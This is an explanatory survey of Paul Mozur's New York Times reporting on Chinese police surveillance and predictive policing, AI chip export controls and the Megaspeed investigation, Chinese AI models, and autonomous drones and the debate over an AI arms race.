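By then China had expelled Mozur, and he could no longer go to places like Zhengzhou to see the cameras himself. Procurement documents became his main source. Bouchard's *New York Times Reporters Discuss Covering China’s Expanding Surveillance State* describes an Overseas Press Club event where he discussed the work with Muyi Xiao, a Times reporter who had grown up in China. Mozur valued the candid detail in the notices because police had to tell contractors what they needed, he said, "in a way that you wouldn't otherwise get".

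Chinese law requires agencies to publish procurement notices, but they are scattered across web pages that are hard to search, and they often disappear quickly. ChinaFile had collected them for years and gave the Times more than 100,000. The collection grew out of a 2020 project in which ChinaFile searched a government procurement website for notices that contained a surveillance term, such as "facial recognition camera", and came from a body responsible for watching the public, such as a police bureau. That search found 76,375 notices, of which about 7,000 had supplementary documents, some of them hundreds of pages long. Most of the useful detail, including officials' reasons for buying, was in these supplements.

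ChinaFile disclosed several flaws in its data. One purchase can produce several notices, and the search term *ping'an*, part of the name of a surveillance programme, also means "peaceful" and appears in many place names. The most serious gap is in Xinjiang, which accounted for only 176 notices, or about 0.2 percent, although it has almost 2 percent of China's people and by far its heaviest surveillance. ChinaFile suspected that officials had deleted some notices after news reports about them. Comparing provinces by their number of notices would therefore greatly understate surveillance in Xinjiang.

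The Times published its findings in June 2022, after more than a year of analysis. *Four Takeaways From a Times Investigation Into China’s Expanding Surveillance State* (Qian, Xiao and colleagues, 2022), which Mozur co-wrote with three others, summarised them.

Phone trackers, which Mozur and Krolik had found at apartment gates in 2019, were now in use in all 31 of mainland China's provinces and regions. In 2017, police in Beijing had asked for trackers that would collect the owner's usernames on Chinese social media as well as the phone's identifying number. Police in a Guangdong county hoped to detect a Uyghur-to-Chinese dictionary app, which would suggest that the phone's owner was Uyghur.

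Police were also starting to collect voice prints, numerical descriptions of a voice that software can compare much as it compares faces. In the southern city of Zhongshan, they wanted facial recognition cameras fitted with recorders that could pick up sound within a radius of at least 300 feet.

A contractor built the first regional database of iris scans in Xinjiang around 2017. It could hold scans of up to 30 million people, more than the region's population. The contractor later won work on large databases elsewhere in China.

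The DNA programme may be the most far-reaching of these, because it covers people who never gave a sample. A father passes his Y chromosome to his sons almost unchanged, so one man's profile also largely describes his brothers, his father, his paternal uncles and their sons. A partial match with male DNA from a crime scene can lead police to the right family, whose members they can then test one by one. Police in many countries use this technique, but experts told the Times that China stood out for trying to collect as many samples as possible, including from men with no connection to a crime. The reporters traced the first large database to Henan in 2014, and by 2022 at least 25 of the 31 provinces and regions had built one.

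### Predictive policing

The second investigation, *An Invisible Cage* (Mozur, Xiao and Liu, 2022), was about what police do with this data. Predictive policing software searches records for patterns and flags people or events before any offence has happened. Most of the Chinese systems the reporters found were simpler than that description suggests, because officers had written the patterns themselves.

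In 2020, police in the southern city of Nanning bought a system to look for "more than three key people checking into the same or nearby hotels". It needed hotel check-ins and a list of "key persons", a police term for people who need watching. In various places, the term covered convicted criminals and drug users, but also people with mental illness and people who had complained about officials. Each time a guest checked in, the software could look for the name on the list, count the listed people staying close by, and alert the police when there were four.

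Officers decided how to respond to the alerts. Suzanne Scoggins, who studies Chinese policing at Clark University, told the reporters that police often prioritize alerts about protests and other political problems. Superiors judge officers partly on how they respond to the automated warnings, so ignoring one is risky. The tender doesn't record whether police in Nanning ever went to a hotel because of an alert. The rule doesn't require AI, and it would also flag four recovering drug users traveling to the same wedding.

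Yitu sold a more flexible version, with a fill-in-the-blank menu that let officers choose the group, the place and the number of people. They could ask for a warning whenever four people with a history of protest entered the same park. At the press club, Mozur said police departments competed nationally to invent such rules. He gave the example of flagging convicted drug users as possible dealers if they travelled through more than three districts in a day.

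In 2022, police in Tianjin, a port city near Beijing, bought a system from Hikvision that came closer to real prediction. It scored petitioners, people who take complaints about local officials to higher authorities, on how likely they were to travel to Beijing. The score drew on their family and social ties, past trips and personal circumstances, and officers could add a description of their temperament, such as "paranoid" or "meticulous". The specification raised the risk level of anyone who had low social status or had lived through a major tragedy. Many people petition because officials mishandled a tragedy, so the state's own failures could make a person more suspect. Police planned to use the data later to train machine-learning models. Because the models would learn from records of people the police had already chosen to watch, they would probably repeat those choices.

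Zhang Yuqiao, a 74-year-old petitioner from Shandong province, described trying to evade such systems. To reach Beijing, he turned off his phone, paid cash, bought train tickets to false destinations and hired private drivers to avoid checkpoints. He said that officers now came to his house whenever he turned his phone off. The Tianjin software had a feature for people who tried to evade detection, but Zhang lived elsewhere, and the reporters did not claim that software had prompted the visits.

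Nobody has shown that these systems predict well. If police stop a man on his way to the station, they can't find out whether he would have protested. The article's accounts of successes, such as an alert that exposed a pyramid scheme, came from the police or state media, which had no reason to publicise false alarms. Noam Yuchtman, the economist whose work on protests and police AI purchases is discussed above, told the reporters that accuracy may not matter much to the authorities. A system that keeps sending officers to people's homes can discourage unrest even when it flags the wrong people.

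### What a tender proves

The June 2022 investigations are broader than Mozur's 2019 work, but their evidence for any single system is usually weaker because tenders, unlike the Sanmenxia database, don't come from working systems. In ChinaFile's 2020 collection, 22,061 notices recorded that a company had won a contract, which is better evidence than a request for bids.

Police tenders can differ from what is actually installed. Police in Fuzhou wrote in one that they wanted a facial recognition camera in the lobby of a Days Inn. When the Times asked, the front desk manager said the hotel's camera had no facial recognition and didn't send video to the police. The manager may have been mistaken, or reluctant to admit it, but the tender alone gave no reason for doubt. The Ministry of Public Security itself believed that the country's video systems lacked analytical ability, largely because the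 data was not in one place.

Other evidence suggests the broad picture is right. The Intercept (2021) obtained an Urumqi police database and reported that the authorities there were collecting millions of text messages, contacts and call records. *Smart policing with Chinese characters* (NetAskari, 2025) reproduced screenshots of a system in Hunan province, taken from a 2018 police handbook, that showed officers tracking people through hotel check-ins, trains and flights, and counting a district's ethnic minorities alongside drug addicts and former convicts. NetAskari's writers, who had worked as journalists in China, said police were often surprisingly quick to find them in sensitive regions, but that officers had often entered data badly. Chinese police were plainly building what the tenders described, but it is much less certain how much of it worked in an average county in 2022.

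### Influence operations, Russian surveillance and i-Soon

Mozur also used documents to follow China's propaganda abroad. In December 2021 he and several colleagues reported that state media and local governments had organised and funded trips for foreign video bloggers who defended China, and then promoted their videos. The bloggers said they controlled their own content, which may be true, since a government can pick people who already agree with it. The same month, Xiao, Mozur and Gray Beltran described a Shanghai police tender for fake Facebook and Twitter accounts. In February 2023, Adam Satariano and Mozur wrote about "Wolf News", whose human-looking presenters had been generated with commercial software from Synthesia, a London company. Pro-China accounts had spread the videos. Graphika, the research firm that found them, said this was the first known use of invented video presenters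 in a state-aligned campaign. The presenters' speech was stilted, and very few people watched the videos.

Russia was building a surveillance industry of its own after its invasion of Ukraine. In July 2023 Krolik, Mozur and Satariano used leaked company documents to describe tools that Russian suppliers were offering to the security services. One could detect when someone made a call or sent a file on WhatsApp, Signal or Telegram. It recognised each kind of activity from the timing and amount of data sent, though it couldn't read the encrypted messages. By comparing these patterns across users, investigators could work out who was probably talking to whom.

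In February 2024 someone posted hundreds of internal files from i-Soon, a Chinese company that hacked foreign targets for the police and other state agencies. Mozur, Keith Bradsher, John Liu and Krolik reported that i-Soon listed access to a private website of Vietnam's traffic police at $15,000. Employees complained about low pay in leaked chats. In March 2025 the US Justice Department charged eight i-Soon employees and two Chinese police officers over the hacking.

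## Chips, AI companies and autonomous weapons, 2023 to 2026

Mozur and Clark had found nothing illegal about the chips in the Urumqi computing centre, but in October 2022 the US government barred the sale of the most powerful AI chips to China. Training an AI model means repeatedly adjusting billions of numbers, and a company with ten times as many chips can do roughly ten times as much of this work in the same time. Research papers and software are easy to share across borders, but very few companies can make advanced chips. Nvidia, a California company, designs most of the leading AI chips, and the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company, or TSMC, makes them.

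Mozur and John Liu profiled TSMC's founder, Morris Chang, in August 2023. Chang, who was born in China and spent 25 years at Texas Instruments, started TSMC in 1987 to make chips that other companies designed. He told them that the United States and its allies controlled the industry's choke points and that China could do little about it. China showed in 2025 that it had more leverage than Chang had suggested, when it restricted exports of rare earths, metals that American manufacturers need. In the truce that followed, Washington suspended a rule that had extended the Entity List to subsidiaries of listed companies.

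### How restricted chips can reach China

Restricted chips also get past export controls. In July 2024, Mozur and colleagues traced part of Russia's supply to shell companies at one Hong Kong address, in an article that The Japan Times also ran. Russia had obtained nearly $4 billion worth of restricted chips since invading Ukraine.

In October 2025, Ana Swanson, Tripp Mickle, Mozur and Mara Hvistendahl described a possible route into China through Megaspeed, a little-known data centre company in Singapore, in The New York Times' *A Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales* (2025). In an interview excerpted in Roush's *How the NY Times broke its NVIDIA story* (2026), Mickle said the reporters had started from industry gossip and a LinkedIn photograph. The photograph showed Alice Huang, who called herself Megaspeed's chief executive, at a party in Taipei with Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang,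 who is not related to her.

American chip export rules cover the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies. In 2023 the Chinese gaming and cloud company 7Road, whose owners include the central government, split off its Singapore operation, which became Megaspeed. Nvidia judged Megaspeed to be Singaporean. If it had still been a Chinese subsidiary, its purchases would have been illegal.

In early 2024 Megaspeed set up a Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, to receive the goods. Speedmatrix bought most of them from Aivres, a California company owned by the Chinese manufacturer Inspur. Inspur has been on the Entity List since 2023 for supporting the Chinese military, but legal experts told the reporters that Aivres could buy freely as an American company. Between June 2024 and June 2025 Speedmatrix received more than 200 shipments, worth nearly $2 billion. One contained $25.4 million worth of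 servers with H800 chips, a slowed-down model that Nvidia designed for China before Washington barred its sale there too.

Once the chips are in Malaysia, Chinese companies can rent them over the internet, which is often legal, or someone can ship them on to China, which is illegal. The evidence that Megaspeed rented chips to Chinese companies was fairly good, since its human resources manager said most of its clients were Chinese. The evidence for smuggling was circumstantial. In September 2024 a US official visited Megaspeed's data centre in Malaysia, where Nvidia equipment was still in boxes. Smugglers sometimes keep equipment on show for inspectors before moving it on. But Megaspeed had bought about a billion dollars' worth in three months, and it may not have had time to install everything. The reporters wrote that American officials had no conclusive evidence.

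Nvidia said its staff had visited Megaspeed in October 2025, in the week the article appeared, and "found no evidence of diversion". Megaspeed said it obeyed all the relevant laws. Four days after the article came out, Cotton (2025), a Republican senator, treated diversion as fact in a letter to the Commerce Secretary about "yet another case of diversion". He also described Alice Huang, a Megaspeed executive, as a former reporter for Chinese state media, a detail from her biography that the Times had been unable to confirm.

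Later disclosures made Nvidia's answers look incomplete. In October 2025, Nvidia told the Times that Megaspeed had placed no new orders for months, but didn't explain why. *Trump Admin Threatens Action Against Megaspeed Amid Nvidia Scandal*, by Greenwood and Cameron, reports that Nvidia had put the company on its "no sell" list that June, a month after American investigators asked for its sales records. The US inquiry began in 2024 and is now a criminal investigation led by the Justice Department. Singapore has been investigating Megaspeed and Alice Huang separately since February 2025 over possible false declarations about server purchases.

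Chips still reached Megaspeed after the sales block. *Nvidia ignored warning signs as Chinese chip smuggling fears rose* (2026), a new Times investigation reprinted in The Business Times, found shipping records for another $800 million worth of technology. The deliveries began in October 2025, the month the Times reported that Megaspeed's purchases had stalled. The reporters also obtained a travel schedule that listed a meeting between Jensen Huang and Alice Huang in Beijing in July 2025, after the block, though nobody has established that they met. He has since acknowledged an affair with her. American intelligence officials concluded that she gave information to Chinese intelligence officers during the affair, but he disputes that she is a Chinese asset. He resigned in November 2026, and Nvidia's board reinstated him less than two weeks later.

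On X, Mozur pointed to another customer in the December investigation. According to Raw Story's *Scathing new report on Trump-backed tech CEO dubbed 'massive national security scandal'* (2026), a reseller had bought $28 million in Nvidia technology for a supposed Singapore company that claimed to apply blockchain to e-cigarettes and had no phone number. About three dozen of Nvidia's 42,000 employees worked on trade compliance. This is good evidence of weak checks, but as Rakesh Bhandari of the University of California, Berkeley, pointed out, it doesn't show that senior managers knew where the chips were going.

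In 2025 Jensen Huang played down smuggling, joking that a system built with Nvidia's Blackwell chips weighed nearly two tons and wouldn't fit in a backpack. The December investigation quoted a Taiwanese indictment in which a defendant asked for a forklift. At a Senate hearing on December 3, 2026, Huang testified that he now believed people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips, PBS News reported. He maintained that Nvidia had complied with export controls. Newsweek reported that a Justice Department official had no evidence of wrongdoing by him or the company.

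His testimony settles little about Megaspeed. The shipments that outsiders have traced all the way to China are far smaller than Megaspeed's purchases. C4ADS, which had also analysed corporate records for the Megaspeed article, identified 50 shipments, worth about $13.4 million in total, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. That is less than 1 percent of the value of what Megaspeed bought.

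### The Emirati chip deal

Export controls also give the US government something to trade. In September 2025, Eric Lipton, David Yaffe-Bellany, Bradley Hope, Mickle and Mozur examined two deals involving Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the national security adviser of the United Arab Emirates. In early May, Zach Witkoff, a founder of World Liberty Financial, the Trump family's cryptocurrency company, announced that an Emirati investment firm led by the sheikh would use the company's digital dollars to invest $2 billion in the exchange Binance. Two weeks later, the White House agreed to let the Emirates have hundreds of thousands of advanced AI chips, many of them for G42, a technology company the sheikh also controls. Some American officials had worried that G42 might pass technology to China.

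World Liberty's digital currency is a stablecoin, with each unit meant to be worth one dollar. The issuer takes in dollars, invests them in safe assets such as government bonds, and keeps the interest. At 4 percent, $2 billion would earn $80 million a year. *President Trump's Self Enrichment* (2026), the Goldsmith Awards' notice that the Times was a finalist for an investigative reporting prize, also puts the possible income at tens of millions of dollars a year.

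The reporters found no evidence that either side had explicitly offered one deal in return for the other. But Steve Witkoff, Zach's father and a co-founder of World Liberty, had also supported the chip deal while serving as Trump's Middle East envoy. That is a serious conflict of interest even if there was no bargain. The Times won the 2026 Pulitzer Prize for investigative reporting for stories about Trump's conflicts of interest, but The Pulitzer Prizes' *2026 Pulitzer Prizes* (2026) credits the staff and names neither Mozur nor this article.

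### Talent, borrowed models and DeepSeek

Mozur's reporting on the ingredients of AI other than chips shows how closely the Chinese and American industries depend on each other. In June 2020 he and Cade Metz called Chinese talent an American "secret weapon", citing a study by MacroPolo, a Chicago think tank, of researchers whose papers had been accepted at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Nearly a third of the researchers had taken their first degree in China, more than in any other country, but most of that group now lived and worked in the United States.

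When they returned to the subject in March 2024, a new MacroPolo study of the 2022 conference put China's share at almost half, compared with about 18 percent for the United States. Among top researchers working in America, 38 percent came from China and 37 percent were American, up from 27 and 31 percent three years earlier. More Chinese researchers were also staying in China. The change is too large to dismiss, even though conference papers are an imperfect measure because companies increasingly keep their best work secret.

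In February 2024 Mozur, Liu and Metz reported that Chinese companies relied almost entirely on American systems for generative AI. Their main example was 01.AI, the start-up of Kai-Fu Lee, an investor who had shared Mozur's "Sputnik moment" view of Go. The company had built its model on the design of Llama, which Meta had released for anyone to use. 01.AI said this was normal practice and that it had trained its own version from scratch. People in the industry thought China was at least a year behind the United States and might be falling further behind.

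Less than a year later, DeepSeek, a company in Hangzhou, released a model that came close to OpenAI's best on reasoning problems. DeepSeek said it had spent about $5.6 million on the final training run of the underlying model, not counting earlier experiments or the cost of buying the chips. The news cut Nvidia's market value by almost $600 billion in a day.

Mozur called DeepSeek an exception in China's AI industry, which was reasonable in January 2025. A hedge fund paid for its research, so it didn't need to please outside investors, and few Chinese rivals had produced anything comparable. But its models soon stopped being exceptional. That July another Chinese start-up, Moonshot AI, released a strong model, and by October Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, was saying that his company relied heavily on a model from Alibaba. In late 2026 the best models anyone can download come from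 several Chinese companies, and they are some months behind the best American ones. Much of the borrowing between the two countries is now by American companies from Chinese ones, the reverse of what Mozur described in 2024.

China is further behind in chips. In December 2025 the technology publication The Information reported that DeepSeek was developing a new model on smuggled Nvidia Blackwell chips. According to Bloomberg's *DeepSeek Has Used Banned Nvidia Chips, The Information Says* (2025), companies had installed the chips in data centres abroad, waited for inspectors to leave, then taken the machines apart and sent them to China. The Information relied on unnamed sources, and Nvidia called the idea far-fetched.

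Trump approved sales of Nvidia's fairly powerful H200 chips to China in January 2026, but Nvidia had sold none there by May, when Semafor reported that Chinese companies were turning to domestic chips. DeepSeek said in December that Huawei's latest chips were handling substantial live traffic for one of its models, according to TechNode. But answering users' questions is easier to spread across weaker chips than training a large model is, and China still has far less computing power in any one place. The research group Epoch AI estimated in November that one of the country's largest AI data centres, Huawei's in Inner Mongolia, had only about 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest, in Tennessee.

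### Countries without computing power

Most countries lack both the chips and the models. In June 2025 Adam Satariano, Mozur and colleagues used data from Oxford University researchers to show that only 32 countries had data centres specialised for AI. American and Chinese companies operated more than 90 percent of those that other organisations could rent. The researchers looked at what nine big cloud companies offered on their websites, so the count misses machines that governments and companies keep for themselves. It is still a fair measure of what a scientist in Argentina or Kenya can rent nearby.

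In October 2025 Mozur, Satariano and Emiliano Rodríguez Mega reported from Querétaro in central Mexico, where people living near new data centres described longer power cuts and water shortages. The reporters also described fears for underground water supplies in Chile. They acknowledged that it is difficult to blame any particular shortage on one building. Companies often disclose little about their sites' water and power use, which makes the residents' claims harder to check and the companies' denials less convincing.

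Saudi Arabia is trying to spend its way into the small group of countries with computing power. In 2024, Satariano and Mozur described how it had created a $100 billion fund for AI and other technology, and how Washington and Beijing were competing for influence there. Mozur has since followed the effects of the AI boom elsewhere in Asia. India's outsourcing companies sell routine programming that AI can increasingly do, while Asian hardware makers have gained customers as data centres are built.

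### How Ukraine's drones lock onto a target

In July 2024 Mozur and Satariano reported from Ukraine on weapons that needed less and less human control. Outside Kyiv, Oleksii Babenko, the 25-year-old head of the drone company Vyriy, rode a motorcycle while one of his drones chased him with no one piloting it.

An ordinary attack drone sends live video to a pilot, who steers it by radio. It often loses the connection just before it strikes, because the enemy is jamming the signal or because the drone has dropped behind trees or a hill. Lock-on software steers the drone over this last stretch. The pilot marks a vehicle on the screen, and the software stores that part of the image. In each video frame, it searches near the last position for the closest match. If the match has moved to the left of where the drone is heading, the drone turns left. The software repeats this many times a second until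 impact, updating its stored image as the target grows larger. Because the computer is on board, jamming the radio link no longer helps. The software can still lose a target that is hidden by smoke, drives behind a building or passes next to a similar vehicle.

Lock-on doesn't yet make a weapon autonomous in the strict sense, because a person has chosen the target moments earlier. The next step is to train the software on pictures of tanks and let it select one without human input. That takes little extra hardware, so Mozur and Satariano were right to treat lock-on as more than a better steering aid. But the headline, "A.I. Begins Ushering In an Age of Killer Robots", overstates the autonomy of most of the weapons they saw.

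In 2023 Mozur and Valerie Hopkins reported that Ukraine was struggling to get parts for small drones because the supply chains run through Chinese factories.

### Is there an AI arms race?

In April 2026 Sheera Frenkel, Mozur and Satariano widened the subject to the great powers in The New York Times article *Mutually Automated Destruction: The Escalating Global A.I. Arms Race*. It starts with a military parade in Beijing in September 2025, where China showed drones meant to fly alongside fighter jets. Pentagon officials concluded that their own programme was behind. In March 2026 the American company Anduril began making a similar drone in Ohio, three months ahead of schedule.

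The United States had requested more than $13 billion for autonomous systems in its latest budget, and some researchers thought China was spending a similar amount. China was developing ways for dozens of drones to coordinate attacks without human input, and Russia was building drones that could circle and choose targets, according to two American officials. The reporters wrote that "exactly which nation is furthest ahead is unclear", because budgets are secret and many weapons are still in development.

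There are good reasons to call this a race. Officials told the reporters that each side watches the other's factories and parades, and the leaders of all three countries have said that technology will decide who is powerful. But the opening example is weaker evidence, because the US Air Force had chosen Anduril's drone for development in April 2024 and the company announced the Ohio factory in January 2025, months before the parade. China's display may have sped up production, but it didn't start the programme. The officials who said America was lagging were anonymous, and the Pentagon has an interest in defending its budget. Anduril's founder, Palmer Luckey, also has a financial interest in his claim to the reporters that these weapons could deter major wars.

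Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, objected to the term "arms race" in a 2021 essay, *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*. Scholars usually reserve the term for rivals whose military spending is growing unusually fast in response to each other, and Scharre argued that spending on military AI was too small to qualify. The newer figure of $13 billion doesn't overturn his argument, since it is a little over 1 percent of the Pentagon's total request of about $1 trillion. His argument is harder to apply to China, because nobody outside the country can measure its spending well.

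Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official who worked on autonomous weapons, made a different objection in the article. AI is a general-purpose technology like electricity, he told the reporters, "and we don't talk about an electricity arms race." Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist who studies Chinese AI, develops a related idea in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). He argues that countries gain more from spreading such technologies through the whole economy than from inventing them first, and that China has been relatively poor at spreading them. If he is right, comparing each country's best model or drone does little to predict which will be stronger in 20 years, though it may be more useful for predicting how a war next year would go.

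Ding also argued in 2023, with Helen Toner and Jenny Xiao, that fear of falling behind China was a bad reason not to regulate American AI companies, because China was so far behind. In their 2024 article on Chinese start-ups, Mozur, Liu and Metz quoted Xiao, who put the gap at two to three years. The argument is weaker now that the gap is a matter of months.

Mozur's articles therefore include many of the arguments against their own headlines. Besides Horowitz, the April article quotes Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University, who thought that claims about Maven, the Pentagon's AI system for choosing targets, might be overstated and that China probably had a similar system. She had studied thousands of Chinese military procurement documents, which have the same limits as police tenders. The article does not compare the $13 billion with the rest of the Pentagon's budget, and its analogy with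 the dawn of nuclear weapons gives the race more prominence than the doubts.

Mozur's other reporting also fits poorly with the image of a race. The talent studies describe American laboratories with many Chinese researchers, and the 2024 article describes Chinese start-ups building on an American design. Both governments keep trying to pull ahead by cutting the other country off, but that is difficult when the two rely on each other this much.

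Even a mistaken belief in a race can be dangerous. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who helped start Maven, told the reporters that countries might field "untested, unsafe and unproven systems" because each feels the other is hiding something. The article also describes a 2020 RAND exercise in which an American and Japanese system responded to a North Korean missile launch with an unexpected counterattack. China and the United States have made one major agreement on AI weapons, a non-binding 2024 pledge to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons.
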